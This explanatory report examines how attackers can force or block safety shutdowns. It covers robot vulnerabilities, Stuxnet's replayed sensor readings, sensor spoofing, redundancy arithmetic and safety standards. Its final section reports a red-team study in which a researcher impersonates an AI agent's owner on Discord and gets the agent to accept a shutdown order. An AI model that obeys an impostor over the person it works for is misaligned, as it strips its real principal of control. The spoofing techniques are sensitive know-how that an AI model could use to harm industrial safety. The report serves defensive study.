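The American standards institute ANSI says the standard includes security "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". An attack that disables a speed limit is clearly covered, but one that only misplaces welds by 2 millimetres may not be. According to the equipment maker IDEC, the additions include a clause on cybersecurity and another on local control, remote control and a "single point of control". A single point of control means that only one station at a time can command the robot, which matters when a worker is steering the arm by hand and somebody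 else is on the network. *New ISO 10218:2025*, a summary from the Canadian workplace safety organisation WSPS, lists threat assessments among the highlights.

A threat assessment should make designers consider what happens if the pendant's display is false, which an assessment of random faults might leave out. But the new standard doesn't change robots already in factories, and Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* lists military and law enforcement uses among the exclusions from the standard's second part.

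### Robots that walk

The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces, is a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could, without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it, and order a stop or an emergency stop. INCIBE knew of no fix.

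An attacker could also block stop signals to the same robot. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail*, the US government's record of another of the three flaws, says that the connection had no cryptographic protection against an attacker who intercepts and alters messages. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) adds that such an attacker could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator could then no longer stop the robot remotely, and a loss-of-signal stop might not trigger while the attacker's own device kept sending messages. A wired button on the robot's body would help, but someone would have to reach the moving robot to press it.

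Attackers can also take over four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could gain complete control of a robot. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an infected robot could then infect others nearby without human help.

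Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and considered its overall security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. But every unit used the same keys to protect its Bluetooth set-up, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could gain access to all of them.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack on the G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this one could reach the computer that controls the robot's walking. A Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked, without checking who owned the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed this in July and released new robot software on 1 September. That software reportedly blocks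 the attack, but Laflamme had not verified this. Laflamme also said the attack could spread between robots, after trying this with two in one room.

Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of flaws that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched in December 2026. Of its 255 entries specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no mistake by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for only 127, and judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. The figures cover only known flaws, so they don't show what share of robots is vulnerable.

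A wired stop like a factory robot's would only partly protect a humanoid. An arm bolted to the floor can lose power and hold still on its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power while walking may fall on the person who pressed the button. Its designers therefore have good reason to let software bring it to a stable position before cutting the power, which gives an attacker who controls the software a chance to interfere. Humanoids may also rely on safety filters, programs that block or change dangerous movements before the motors carry them out. *Not an Accident* (2026), a study of weaknesses in these filters, notes that security researchers have paid them little attention. A backup timer in separate hardware could limit the danger by cutting the power if the robot hasn't reached a stable position within a second or two, since a fall is usually better than leaving the robot under an attacker's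 control.

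## Can false sensor readings cause or prevent a shutdown?

False sensor readings can cause or prevent a shutdown, because automatic stops depend on sensor readings. An early version of Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used false readings to keep a protection system from acting.

### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The plant enriched uranium by spinning a gas in centrifuges at very low pressure. The gas passed through 15 stages in each cascade, a group of 164 centrifuges. The centrifuges often broke, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the protection system that kept the plant running anyway. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it so that engineers could replace it. Isolating several in the same stage raised the gas pressure there, which strained the rotors of the remaining centrifuges. If a sensor measured too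 much pressure, an exhaust valve released the excess gas.

The early version of Stuxnet infected the controllers that ran this system and placed itself between their normal program and the signals from the plant. It usually passed the signals on unchanged. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The normal program kept running but received only the recording, and its commands to the valves had no effect. The operators' screens and alarm software received the same recording.

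Meanwhile, the malware closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out, so the pressure rose. For the attack to work, the exhaust valves also had to stay shut, but separate pressure controllers operated them. Langner assumes that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal to these controllers.

Authenticating messages between the sensors and the controllers would not have prevented this, because the malware replaced the readings after they arrived. But real pressure readings fluctuate slightly at random, so a monitor that compared each reading with the one from 21 seconds earlier could have detected the looped recording. An operator could also have adjusted a valve and watched whether the pressure responded. A more careful attacker could add fresh noise to the recording, but faking the response to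 a valve requires a model of the process.

Langner thinks the attackers ended each run before it caused a catastrophe, because wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have exposed the sabotage. They more likely wanted the rotors to wear out early. The actual damage and the number of controllers that Stuxnet infected are unknown.

According to Langner, the later and better-known version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the rotors, suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stayed at their last normal values. Many accounts say instead that it replayed recorded readings. The frozen values looked right because the rotors normally ran at a constant speed. However, the attack also slowed whole cascades from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill. Malware in the controllers could not have hidden the change in sound, which staff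 could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection.

### The accidental shutdown at Hatch

On 7 March 2008 a software update accidentally led to an emergency shutdown of Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that an engineer had updated a business-network computer that collected data from one of the plant's control systems. The engineer didn't know that the new software synchronised the data on both. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too.

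The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) shows that the reactor's water level really did fall, whereas Krebs wrote that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in cooling water. The reactor had lost its feedwater, which replaces the water it turns into steam, and it shut down automatically when the level reached a set limit. The level fell another 1.6 metres before emergency pumps restored it, and at its lowest was still about 2.3 metres above the fuel.

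The plant's operator filed this notice within hours, when the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data disrupted the feedwater supply and the safety system then responded correctly to a real shortage. In that case, the stop was necessary because the bad data had created a real danger.

The shutdown lasted 48 hours. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that such shutdowns cost about $1 million a day in replacement power and that each one tests the safety systems, with some chance of a failure. At Hatch, the flow from one emergency system became unsteady, and operators had to control it by hand.

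Weiss also argued that someone could probably cause an accident like this one deliberately. The company already knew that data could flow both ways between the business and control networks, but its engineers didn't remove the connections until after the shutdown. Control software should be able to tell a missing value from a low one. This is easy with a sensor whose current never drops to zero in normal use, but a zero in a computer's memory is ambiguous unless the software also records whether the reading is valid and when it arrived.

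### Fooling the sensor itself

An attacker can also falsify a reading without breaking into any computer. A temperature sensor produces a tiny voltage, which an amplifier enlarges. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses radio interference to make some amplifiers add a small, steady voltage. The equipment can't distinguish this voltage from one caused by a real change in temperature.

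The team aimed a transmitter about as powerful as a walkie-talkie at an infant incubator, which heats or cools its cabin to hold a skin sensor at a set temperature. When the interference lowered the reading, the incubator heated the cabin to 38.5°C in less than ten minutes. When the interference raised the reading, the cabin cooled from 36°C to 29°C, roughly room temperature. Either change could endanger a newborn, but no alarm sounded.

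One of the incubator's alarms compared the skin reading with the set temperature, and it stayed silent because the incubator kept adjusting the cabin until the false reading matched the setting. Another alarm had its own air sensor and a fixed limit of 38.5°C, so it would have sounded if the attack had heated the cabin any further. The incubator had no equivalent alarm for cold, so the cooling attack could continue until the cabin was nearly at room temperature. The separate sensor with a fixed limit therefore protected better than the alarm that relied on the reading the attacker controlled.

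Touch sensors are vulnerable too. *GhostTac* (2026) tested 15 commercial models from eight manufacturers, including sensors from two robot hands, and electromagnetic interference produced false forces on all of them. If a robot relied on such a sensor to stop when it touched someone, a false force could stop it unnecessarily, and a falsely low reading could hide a real contact. The experiments did not include complete robots. One sensor gave a reading of about 173 kilograms, far more than normal handling could produce, so a simple limit on believable values would have caught it.

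Light can have similar effects. *Light Commands* (2020), a paper on using lasers to inject false sounds into microphones, also mentions an earlier attack on infusion pumps, which give patients drugs at a controlled rate. The attackers shone light on the sensor that counted the drops.

Metal shielding helps against interference through the air, but *PowerRadio* (2024) manipulated sensors through their power cables from up to 15 metres away, even when the sensors were inside heavy metal enclosures. Authentication doesn't help against any of these attacks, because the sensor's electronics would compute a valid authentication code for the false reading.

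### How many sensors must an attacker falsify?

If a system has N sensors and trips when at least M of them read too high, the number of sensors an attacker must falsify depends on whether the attacker wants to cause a shutdown or prevent one.

While the process is safe, all the sensors read normal. To force a trip, the attacker must make M of them read too high.

When the process is dangerous, all N sensors read too high. To prevent the trip, the attacker can leave at most M − 1 of them alone and must make the rest read normal:

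N − (M − 1) = N − M + 1.

Adding the two numbers gives:

M + (N − M + 1) = N + 1.

| Rule | Sensors to falsify to force a trip | Sensors to falsify to prevent a trip | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With a fixed number of sensors, a designer can make it harder for false readings to cause a shutdown only by making it easier for them to prevent one, and vice versa. One-of-two voting, which trips when either sensor detects a hazard, suits a process that is safe once it stops, because an attacker must falsify both sensors to suppress the trip. Two-of-two voting, which trips only when both sensors detect a hazard, makes sense only where a needless stop is worse than a missed one. A third sensor allows two-of-three voting, under which an attacker must falsify two readings to either cause or prevent a shutdown.

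These numbers change when a sensor fails. If a two-of-three system ignores a dead sensor but still requires two high readings, it becomes two-of-two, and one false reading can prevent a trip. If it counts the dead sensor as a vote to trip, it becomes one-of-two, and one false reading can force a trip. Attackers may be able to cause such a failure. In the tests for *GhostTac*, interference also disabled one of the touch sensors.

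### One break-in, several false readings

The table assumes that an attacker has to falsify each sensor separately. If the sensors share a network or calibration laptop, an attacker who breaks into it can falsify them all, and can then force or prevent a trip under any voting rule.

Voting relies on the channels failing separately. *SafeDSE* (2026), which catalogues such designs, lists this assumption for a system that runs three versions of the same function. A random hardware fault must affect no more than one version, and a design fault in one version must not be present in the other two. An attacker can violate both conditions. Three sensors with the same false calibration will agree on a false reading, and Triton could load the same program into all three of a safety controller's processors.

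Placing two sensors apart may not prevent interference from affecting both. Tu and colleagues tested a metal chamber for heating and cooling equipment, with one temperature sensor inside and another behind a protective metal panel. Interference shifted both readings at the same time and by similar amounts.

Shared causes matter even without an attacker. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers that can fail separately or together. If q₁ and q₂ are their separate chances of failing and c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both, the chance that both fail is:

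c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂.

Suppose that each barrier fails separately one time in a hundred, and that a shared cause defeats both one time in a thousand:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011.

Without the shared cause, the probability that both barriers fail would be 0.0001, so a cause that seems rare makes a double failure 11 times as likely. If an attacker controls a network that both barriers depend on, the probability of a shared cause, c, is close to 1, and the barriers' separate failure rates hardly matter.

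A designer should therefore count the break-ins an attack requires, not only the sensors. Suppose a plant has three sensors under a two-of-three rule, with two on one network and the third on another. An attacker who takes over the first network controls two readings, enough to force or prevent a trip. If the plant adds a fourth sensor on the second network and adopts a two-of-four rule, one break-in can still force a trip, but preventing one requires three false readings, so the attacker has to break into both networks. If the fourth sensor were on the first network instead, that network would carry three sensors, and one break-in could still prevent a trip.

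*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a dam. In its scenario, an attacker sends the controller a falsely low water level and suppresses the high-water alarm, so the gates stay closed. Conventional safety analysis considers each of these failures, but an attacker can cause them together at the worst moment. The study recommends physically separate communication paths and a check that doesn't depend on the main control equipment.

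Some plants have instead moved toward combining their safety and control systems. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes designs that range from completely separate safety and control networks to a single controller and engineering workstation for both. A shared controller links the two systems even more closely than the workstation through which intruders reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh.

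### Checking readings against physics

A plausibility check compares readings that physical laws connect. Suppose flow meters show 10 litres of water entering a tank every second and 4 litres leaving. The tank should be gaining 6 litres a second, so if its base is 2 square metres, the level should rise by 3 millimetres a second. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one reading is wrong or the tank is leaking.

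An attacker can pass this check by also falsifying one of the flow readings so that inflow appears to equal outflow. The check still helps because the attacker has to falsify more readings, but only if the extra sensors don't share the same weakness.

Such checks can miss many attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues of 36 physical attacks on a water-treatment plant built for research. Rules that software had derived from the plant's normal data caught only 13 to 16 of them (36% to 44%). The rules missed attacks on parts of the process without suitable sensors, and changes small enough to pass for normal variation.

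Estimates of how many readings an attacker must control vary widely. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the values that the detector monitored. Zizzo and colleagues, however, hid attacks on a water-treatment system by falsifying an average of fewer than three of its 12 monitored sensors. The results are compatible because old readings conflict with any current ones that the attacker can't replace, whereas an attacker can tailor false readings to fit the genuine ones. A detector that catches replayed readings may therefore miss tailored ones.

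*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes another attack, which changes the arrival time of the data but not the values. A system that checks values but not their age may miss it.

Attackers can also target detectors that learn from data. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes attacks that corrupt the training data so that the detector learns the wrong alarm threshold. Other attacks search only for false readings that obey the relevant physical relationships. The paper notes that studies of these attacks use physics to help the attacker, and that none measures how much a strict physical law limits the attacker's choices. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how well a plausibility check protects against an attacker who knows about it.

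Writing good rules also takes detailed knowledge of the plant. *PIA* (2026) uses a language model to write them from the plant's documentation and a record of normal operation, with no examples of attacks. The detector is also meant to identify the component responsible for each alarm. This could make plausibility checks much easier to write, but no rule can check a quantity that no sensor measures.

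### Mixing sensor types

Using different types of sensor makes it harder for one attack to falsify every reading. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives the example of a cooling failure, which sensors can detect from flow, pressure or temperature. It recommends that barriers also differ in their technology, signal paths and power sources. Even a fully independent barrier gives little protection if it acts too late. For example, a temperature sensor may respond only after a blocked flow has done damage.

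In *SoK*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks on sensors and concluded that it is difficult to falsify several at once, even when they measure the same thing. Motion sensors of different makes, for instance, usually respond to different pitches of sound. But extra sensors don't help against interference that travels along shared wiring, because it can reach them all.

The effect of a false reading also depends on how the system combines its sensors. Many systems blend several sensors into one estimate and give more weight to those that seem most reliable at the time. Xiao and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars, which can combine satellite positioning with laser and motion sensors. When the laser and motion sensors are both uncertain, the estimate depends mostly on satellite positioning, so an attacker who falsifies that positioning can mislead the car. For a shutdown,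 it is therefore safer to give each type of sensor its own limit and let any of them trip the system than to blend their readings. However, a single false reading can then force a stop.

### Responding to a suspicious reading

Shutting down whenever sensors disagree involves the same trade-off as the voting rules. If three sensors measure the same pressure and any disagreement causes a trip, an attacker needs one false reading to force a stop and three to prevent one, so the total is still four. Ordinary sensor faults would also cause more needless stops.

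Warning an operator instead avoids those stops but relies on the operator to respond correctly. HSE assumes that people fail to do so about one time in ten, even when no attacker is trying to mislead them.

Responding to a false reading can also give the attacker new access. *Safety Graph* (2026) models an attacker who makes a pressure sensor appear to fail. Staff follow the safety procedure and connect a previously offline workstation to the network. The operators think the plant has recovered, but the attacker can now use the workstation to disable other protection, which eventually leads to a ruptured reactor. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why whatever staff use to check a suspicious sensor should stay off the network, such as a mechanical pressure gauge read in person.

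## Why did certified safety systems leave these openings?

Certified safety systems left these openings because certification deals mainly with breakdowns and mistakes, not deliberate attacks.

### How engineers measure safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical plants and other process industries. Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes the steps the two standards share. Engineers list the hazards, such as excess pressure in a vessel, and estimate how severe the harm could be and how often it is likely to occur. If the risk is too high, they redesign the plant or add a safety function, such as a trip that closes the supply valve.

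Each occasion on which the safety function has to act is a demand. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines a safety integrity level as a target for the probability of a dangerous failure. For a function that rarely has to act, the target is a chance of failing on demand. For one in constant use, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
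|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For a function that has to act about once a year, the two columns allow roughly the same number of accidents, because the hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller and a year has nearly 10,000 hours.

### One channel and three

Suppose a sensor, a controller and a valve form a single channel that protects a vessel. Some faults raise an alarm at once, but others, such as a valve stuck open, stay hidden until somebody tests the channel or needs it. Suppose these dangerous undetected failures occur 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or about once in 114 years, and technicians test the channel every year.

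Just after a test, the channel certainly works. Just before the next one, 8,760 hours later, the chance that it has failed is 8,760 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.0088. The average over the year is half of that:

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³, or one in 228.

That figure falls within level 2. If the pressure rises too high once every ten years, the trip should fail to prevent an accident about once every 2,300 years.

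A plant that wants level 3 could install three channels and trip when any two detect excess pressure. The protection then fails only if at least two channels are dead at once. If they fail independently, the average chance of this is about (10⁻⁶ × 8,760)², or one in 13,000.

But channels also fail together. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several channels, such as a flood, a batch of faulty parts, or a technician who makes the same mistake on all three sensors. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures are of this kind and disable all three. The remaining 95% are independent:

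(0.95 × 0.00876)² + 0.05 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00007 + 0.00022 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 3,500.

This is within level 3, but common causes now account for about three quarters of the total. Adding a fourth identical channel would therefore help very little.

These calculations cover broken parts. A design mistake, such as the wrong pressure limit in a program, doesn't occur at a measurable rate, so IEC 61508 addresses it with rules for how developers work. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, even level 1 demands documented development, thorough checking and independent assessment. Malicious code resembles a design mistake more than a broken part, except that an attacker chooses it for its effect.

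### Why an attacker doesn't fit the calculation

An attacker can choose when to disable the channel and when to cause the demand, whereas the figure of one in 228 is an average over the year for demands that come at random. Someone who disables the channel the day after its test may have a year until the next test, and can raise the pressure during that time. Malware might even let the channel work normally during the test.

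An attacker can also hit all three channels at once, for example through a shared engineering workstation. Setting the common-cause share to 100% in the formula gives a probability of failure on demand of 4.4 × 10⁻³, so three channels are no better than one. That figure is too low for an attack, because the formula uses the rate at which parts break by chance. Once the attacker has disabled all three channels, the probability is 100%.

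Finally, an attacker can repeat a successful attack. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin gives the example of an electrical protection device that normally malfunctions once a year. An intruder reprograms it, the owner replaces it, and the intruder reprograms the new one the next day, so a safety analysis based on one malfunction a year no longer applies.

An attacker who raises the pressure in the vessel every day instead of once a year, but leaves the single channel alone, only doubles the accident rate. The channel still breaks once in 114 years. With one demand a year, the annual test finds about half of these failures in time, which gives one accident in 228 years. With daily demands, nearly every failure leads to an accident. This calculation leaves out the extra strain on the vessel. Repeating an attack that disables the trip is far worse, because it can succeed every time until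 somebody closes the opening.

Adding attacks to the calculation would require data that nobody has. Level 3 allows a failure chance of up to 0.001, and random faults already account for 0.00029 of that, so the owner would have to show that the chance of finding the channels disabled by an attacker is below about 0.0007. Thomas (2017), discussing security and probability, knew of no system that had withstood a systematic attack, and advised assuming that weaknesses exist unless there is strong proof of security.

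### Should the safety case include attacks?

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue in *Security-Informed Safety* that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They work with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. They note that considering attackers may change the likelihood of an accident but not the hazards. For example, a vessel can burst whether a valve sticks shut or somebody holds it shut.

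One analysis of the safety case for a simple device, such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, found that attacks affected almost every part of it. The claim that the device is safe must now specify which attackers it can withstand. Ensuring that it is configured correctly may require a check by a second person and tighter control over access to the configuration tools. The claim that the supplier delivered the same device that assessors examined becomes especially important, because someone could have tampered with it on the way. Test results also need protection, since a compromised software tool could insert malicious code or hide a fault. A device that was safe when installed may also become unsafe as attackers improve, so the owner may have to replace it sooner.

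In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) argues for separating safety and IT security, and their certification, as far as possible. Braband, who works at Siemens, points out that targeted attacks are not random and that the danger can change overnight when somebody discovers a flaw. Past statistics are therefore a poor guide, and a safety authority can hardly approve a railway based on someone's personal estimate of the odds.

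Separation also makes repairs easier, because owners can patch security software without disturbing certified safety software. Railway contracts usually require more than 25 years of support, so the software will need many patches. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying it can be tricky to show that, after even "small" changes to its software, a device is equivalent to the one assessors examined.

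The lack of a reliable rate for attacks is a poor reason to leave them out of the safety case, even if it justifies not quantifying them. IEC 61508 requires engineers to take precautions against design mistakes, which also lack a reliable rate. The argument about patches is stronger, but it supports separating the software more than separating the analysis. Braband does not want complete separation either, and would put security requirements that affect safety into the safety case.

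Ladkin suggests replacing probability with five levels that describe how close a weakness is to being used:

1. Nobody knows of the weakness.
2. Somebody knows of it, but no method of exploiting it is known.
3. A method exists.
4. There is also a way to get it into the particular system.
5. The malicious code is in place.

The owner would combine the level with the severity of the possible harm. This avoids inventing a probability, but the level depends on what attackers know, which the owner may not. In July 2017 Petro Rabigh would probably have put the flaw in its safety controllers at level 1, as an unknown weakness, although the intruders had already found it. So the levels are more useful for deciding how to respond to a published flaw than for judging how safe a plant is.

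### What the safety standards require

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions deliberate attacks in security clauses that Ladkin quotes in full. Engineers must consider reasonably foreseeable hazards from "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a security threat, they "should" analyse it and then look for vulnerabilities, but in IEC standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The part on hardware has no security clauses. The part on software requires a safety manual to describe any security measures the developers took, but does not require them to take any.

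A note in the same standard, which applies directly to forged stops, advises engineers to consider whether a safety function that acts without cause could create a new hazard. Stopping a train on a bridge or cutting the power to a walking humanoid can create such a hazard. An engineer who followed this advice would not classify every needless stop as safe.

Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required plants to carry out a security risk assessment of their safety instrumented systems and to design those systems to withstand the risks it identifies. The standard also requires access protection for the functions that let engineers change the safety program or bypass a trip. The Triton intruders reached functions of this kind through an engineering workstation. The standard recommends, but does not require, that bypasses leave alarms and manual shutdown working.

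Ladkin concludes that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 would eliminate the weaknesses that the British policy institute Chatham House reported at nuclear plants in 2015. These included default passwords, undocumented internet connections, and operators who charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. The criticism is fair for IEC 61508, which leaves the choice of defences almost entirely open, but it seems harsh on IEC 61511, whose rules on engineering access address a route that attackers have used. Even so, requiring a login gives limited protection against an intruder who has stolen one.

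### Grading the attacker

IEC 62443, a separate series of industrial security standards, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) lists its four security levels. The cases in the last column are rough comparisons and do not come from the standard.

| Security level | Whom it should withstand | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
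| 1 | People who cause a violation casually or by accident | The software update that led to the Hatch shutdown |
| 2 | Attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Pranksters who send Poland's radio stop signal |
| 3 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems | Criminals with the skills of the crane researchers |
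| 4 | Attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems and high motivation | The intruders behind Triton |

The owner divides a plant into zones and gives each zone a security level in each of seven areas, such as access control, integrity and availability. A zone might need level 4 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality. Safety integrity levels do not correspond to security levels, so a controller certified to safety integrity level 3 for random failures may offer little protection against the attackers that security level 3 is meant to stop.

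Braband compared the railway safety standards with the 41 requirements for security level 1. The standards directly covered more than half, and railways usually met about another quarter as good practice. Safety cases usually did not address the remaining ten or so, most of which concerned keeping a system available during an attack or recording who had done what. Ordinary safety work therefore covered most of security level 1, but this is the lowest level and doesn't cover protection against deliberate attacks.

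Choosing a security level is harder than defining one. A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443, which IEC's members voted down, based the level on the product of two scores from 1 to 5, one for an attack's likelihood and one for its impact. An unlikely attack (2) with a critical impact (5), which might destroy the plant, would score 10 and get level 2, the same as a certain attack (5) with a minor impact (2). Braband showed that in a typical scheme of this kind, risks with the same score can differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

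Under a German railway standard from 2015, assessors set the security level by first grading the attacker's resources and know-how. They then subtract one level if the attack requires access to the site, if investigators could trace it, or if it has little effect on safety. A prankster with a cheap radio would start at level 2. If the assessors decide that a forged stop has little effect on safety, the level drops to 1, which requires no protection against deliberate attack. Braband also proposes level 1 as the default for availability, because availability has little effect on railway safety. A railway can therefore meet its security targets and still leave forged stops possible.

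### Can safety engineers assume that security works?

IEC (2019) published a technical report, TR 63069, on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It relies on a "security environment", a protected area around the safety system. Ladkin (2019) explains in *IEC TR 63069* that safety engineers working within that area analyse the risks as if its defences keep attackers out. In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, Hunter (2019) quotes the underlying principle that security measures should protect safety functions from threats.

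Ladkin accepts that principle but rejects the next sentence, which bases the evaluation of safety functions on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures", as quoted in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*. Ladkin also disputes that engineers can completely separate the two analyses, since a security measure can interfere with safety. For example, a login can delay an emergency stop. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, calls the whole document "a misleading guide".

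Assuming that the defences work is useful for calculating how often hardware will fail, because that calculation can't include attackers anyway. The assumption is dangerous if nobody also asks what happens when the defences fail. Engineers could analyse each hazard twice, first with the defences working and then with an attacker in control of everything programmable. They wouldn't need to estimate how likely the attack is. If nothing would prevent an explosion in the second case, the plant needs protection that no software can change, such as a relief valve.

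The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps most of the present division. Voting on its final text closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition's requirements on malicious action apply only to the hazard and risk analysis. It refers readers to IEC 62443 for defences and to TR 63069 for coordination. Ladkin wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out" of an earlier draft. That description would slightly exaggerate the omission from the final text.

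The part on hardware has new requirements on common-cause failures. These requirements may make the 5% in the calculation above more reliable, but that figure would still cover only accidental failures.

### The duty to protect machines against corruption

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require safeguards that the general safety standard does not require. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption" and ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

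Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. If the crane controllers that Trend Micro tested had kept such records, owners could have distinguished reprogramming from a breakdown. The records might not show a forged radio command, because it changes nothing in the software.

The rule covers malicious attempts that lead to a "hazardous situation". A forged command that lowers a load onto a worker clearly qualifies, but one that keeps a crane idle may not. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers more reason to prevent suppressed stops and dangerous movements than forged stops.

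It also leaves open what counts as adequate protection. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to fill in the details, and IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reported in 2026 that the standard had reached its final draft. In January 2026 CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), which other industry groups also signed, asked for a delay until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full. The delay would let manufacturers prepare for both laws at once.

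CECIMO estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each basic machine design. The listed items total €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. Manufacturers will need much of that work for the Cyber Resilience Act anyway, so a delay would save far less than the full amount. The complaint about timing is more convincing, because CECIMO expected the detailed standards only in late 2026, weeks before the duty begins. The request for a delay seems to have failed, since in August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave January 2027 as the starting date, with no exception for the security rules.

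EUROGIP also reports that the European Union has moved its technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. They will cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people near a machine.

The regulation does not require owners to upgrade machines already in use, and it excludes trains and other rail vehicles. It also exempts safety components that the machine's original manufacturer supplies as identical replacements. The owner of an old crane may therefore be able to replace a broken radio receiver with an identical one that accepts recorded commands.

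## Have AI systems already accepted false stop orders?

At least one AI system has accepted a shutdown order from an impostor, although the published account doesn't show that it shut down. The system was an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to do things such as send emails, edit files or browse the web. Sometimes the program that runs the model recognises a stop order and halts the model directly. Otherwise the model processes the order as ordinary text and generates a response. This second kind of stop depends on software, as a robot's on-screen stop button does, but a stranger may be able to trigger or prevent it just by choosing the right words.

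### An impostor with the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to mislead a small group of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools. Each agent's owner gave it orders through the chat service Discord.

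A researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because Discord gives every account a fixed ID, and the researcher's ID was still the same.

The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the researcher as Chris because of the name and tone, and moved on to a request to shut down the system.

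The case study is inconsistent about whether Ash then shut down. According to its summary, Ash complied with the shutdown, but in a screenshot caption Ash only "begins preparing" one, and the detailed account never describes Ash going offline. The caption is probably safer to rely on. Ash accepted a false stop order, but the evidence doesn't show that the stop took effect.

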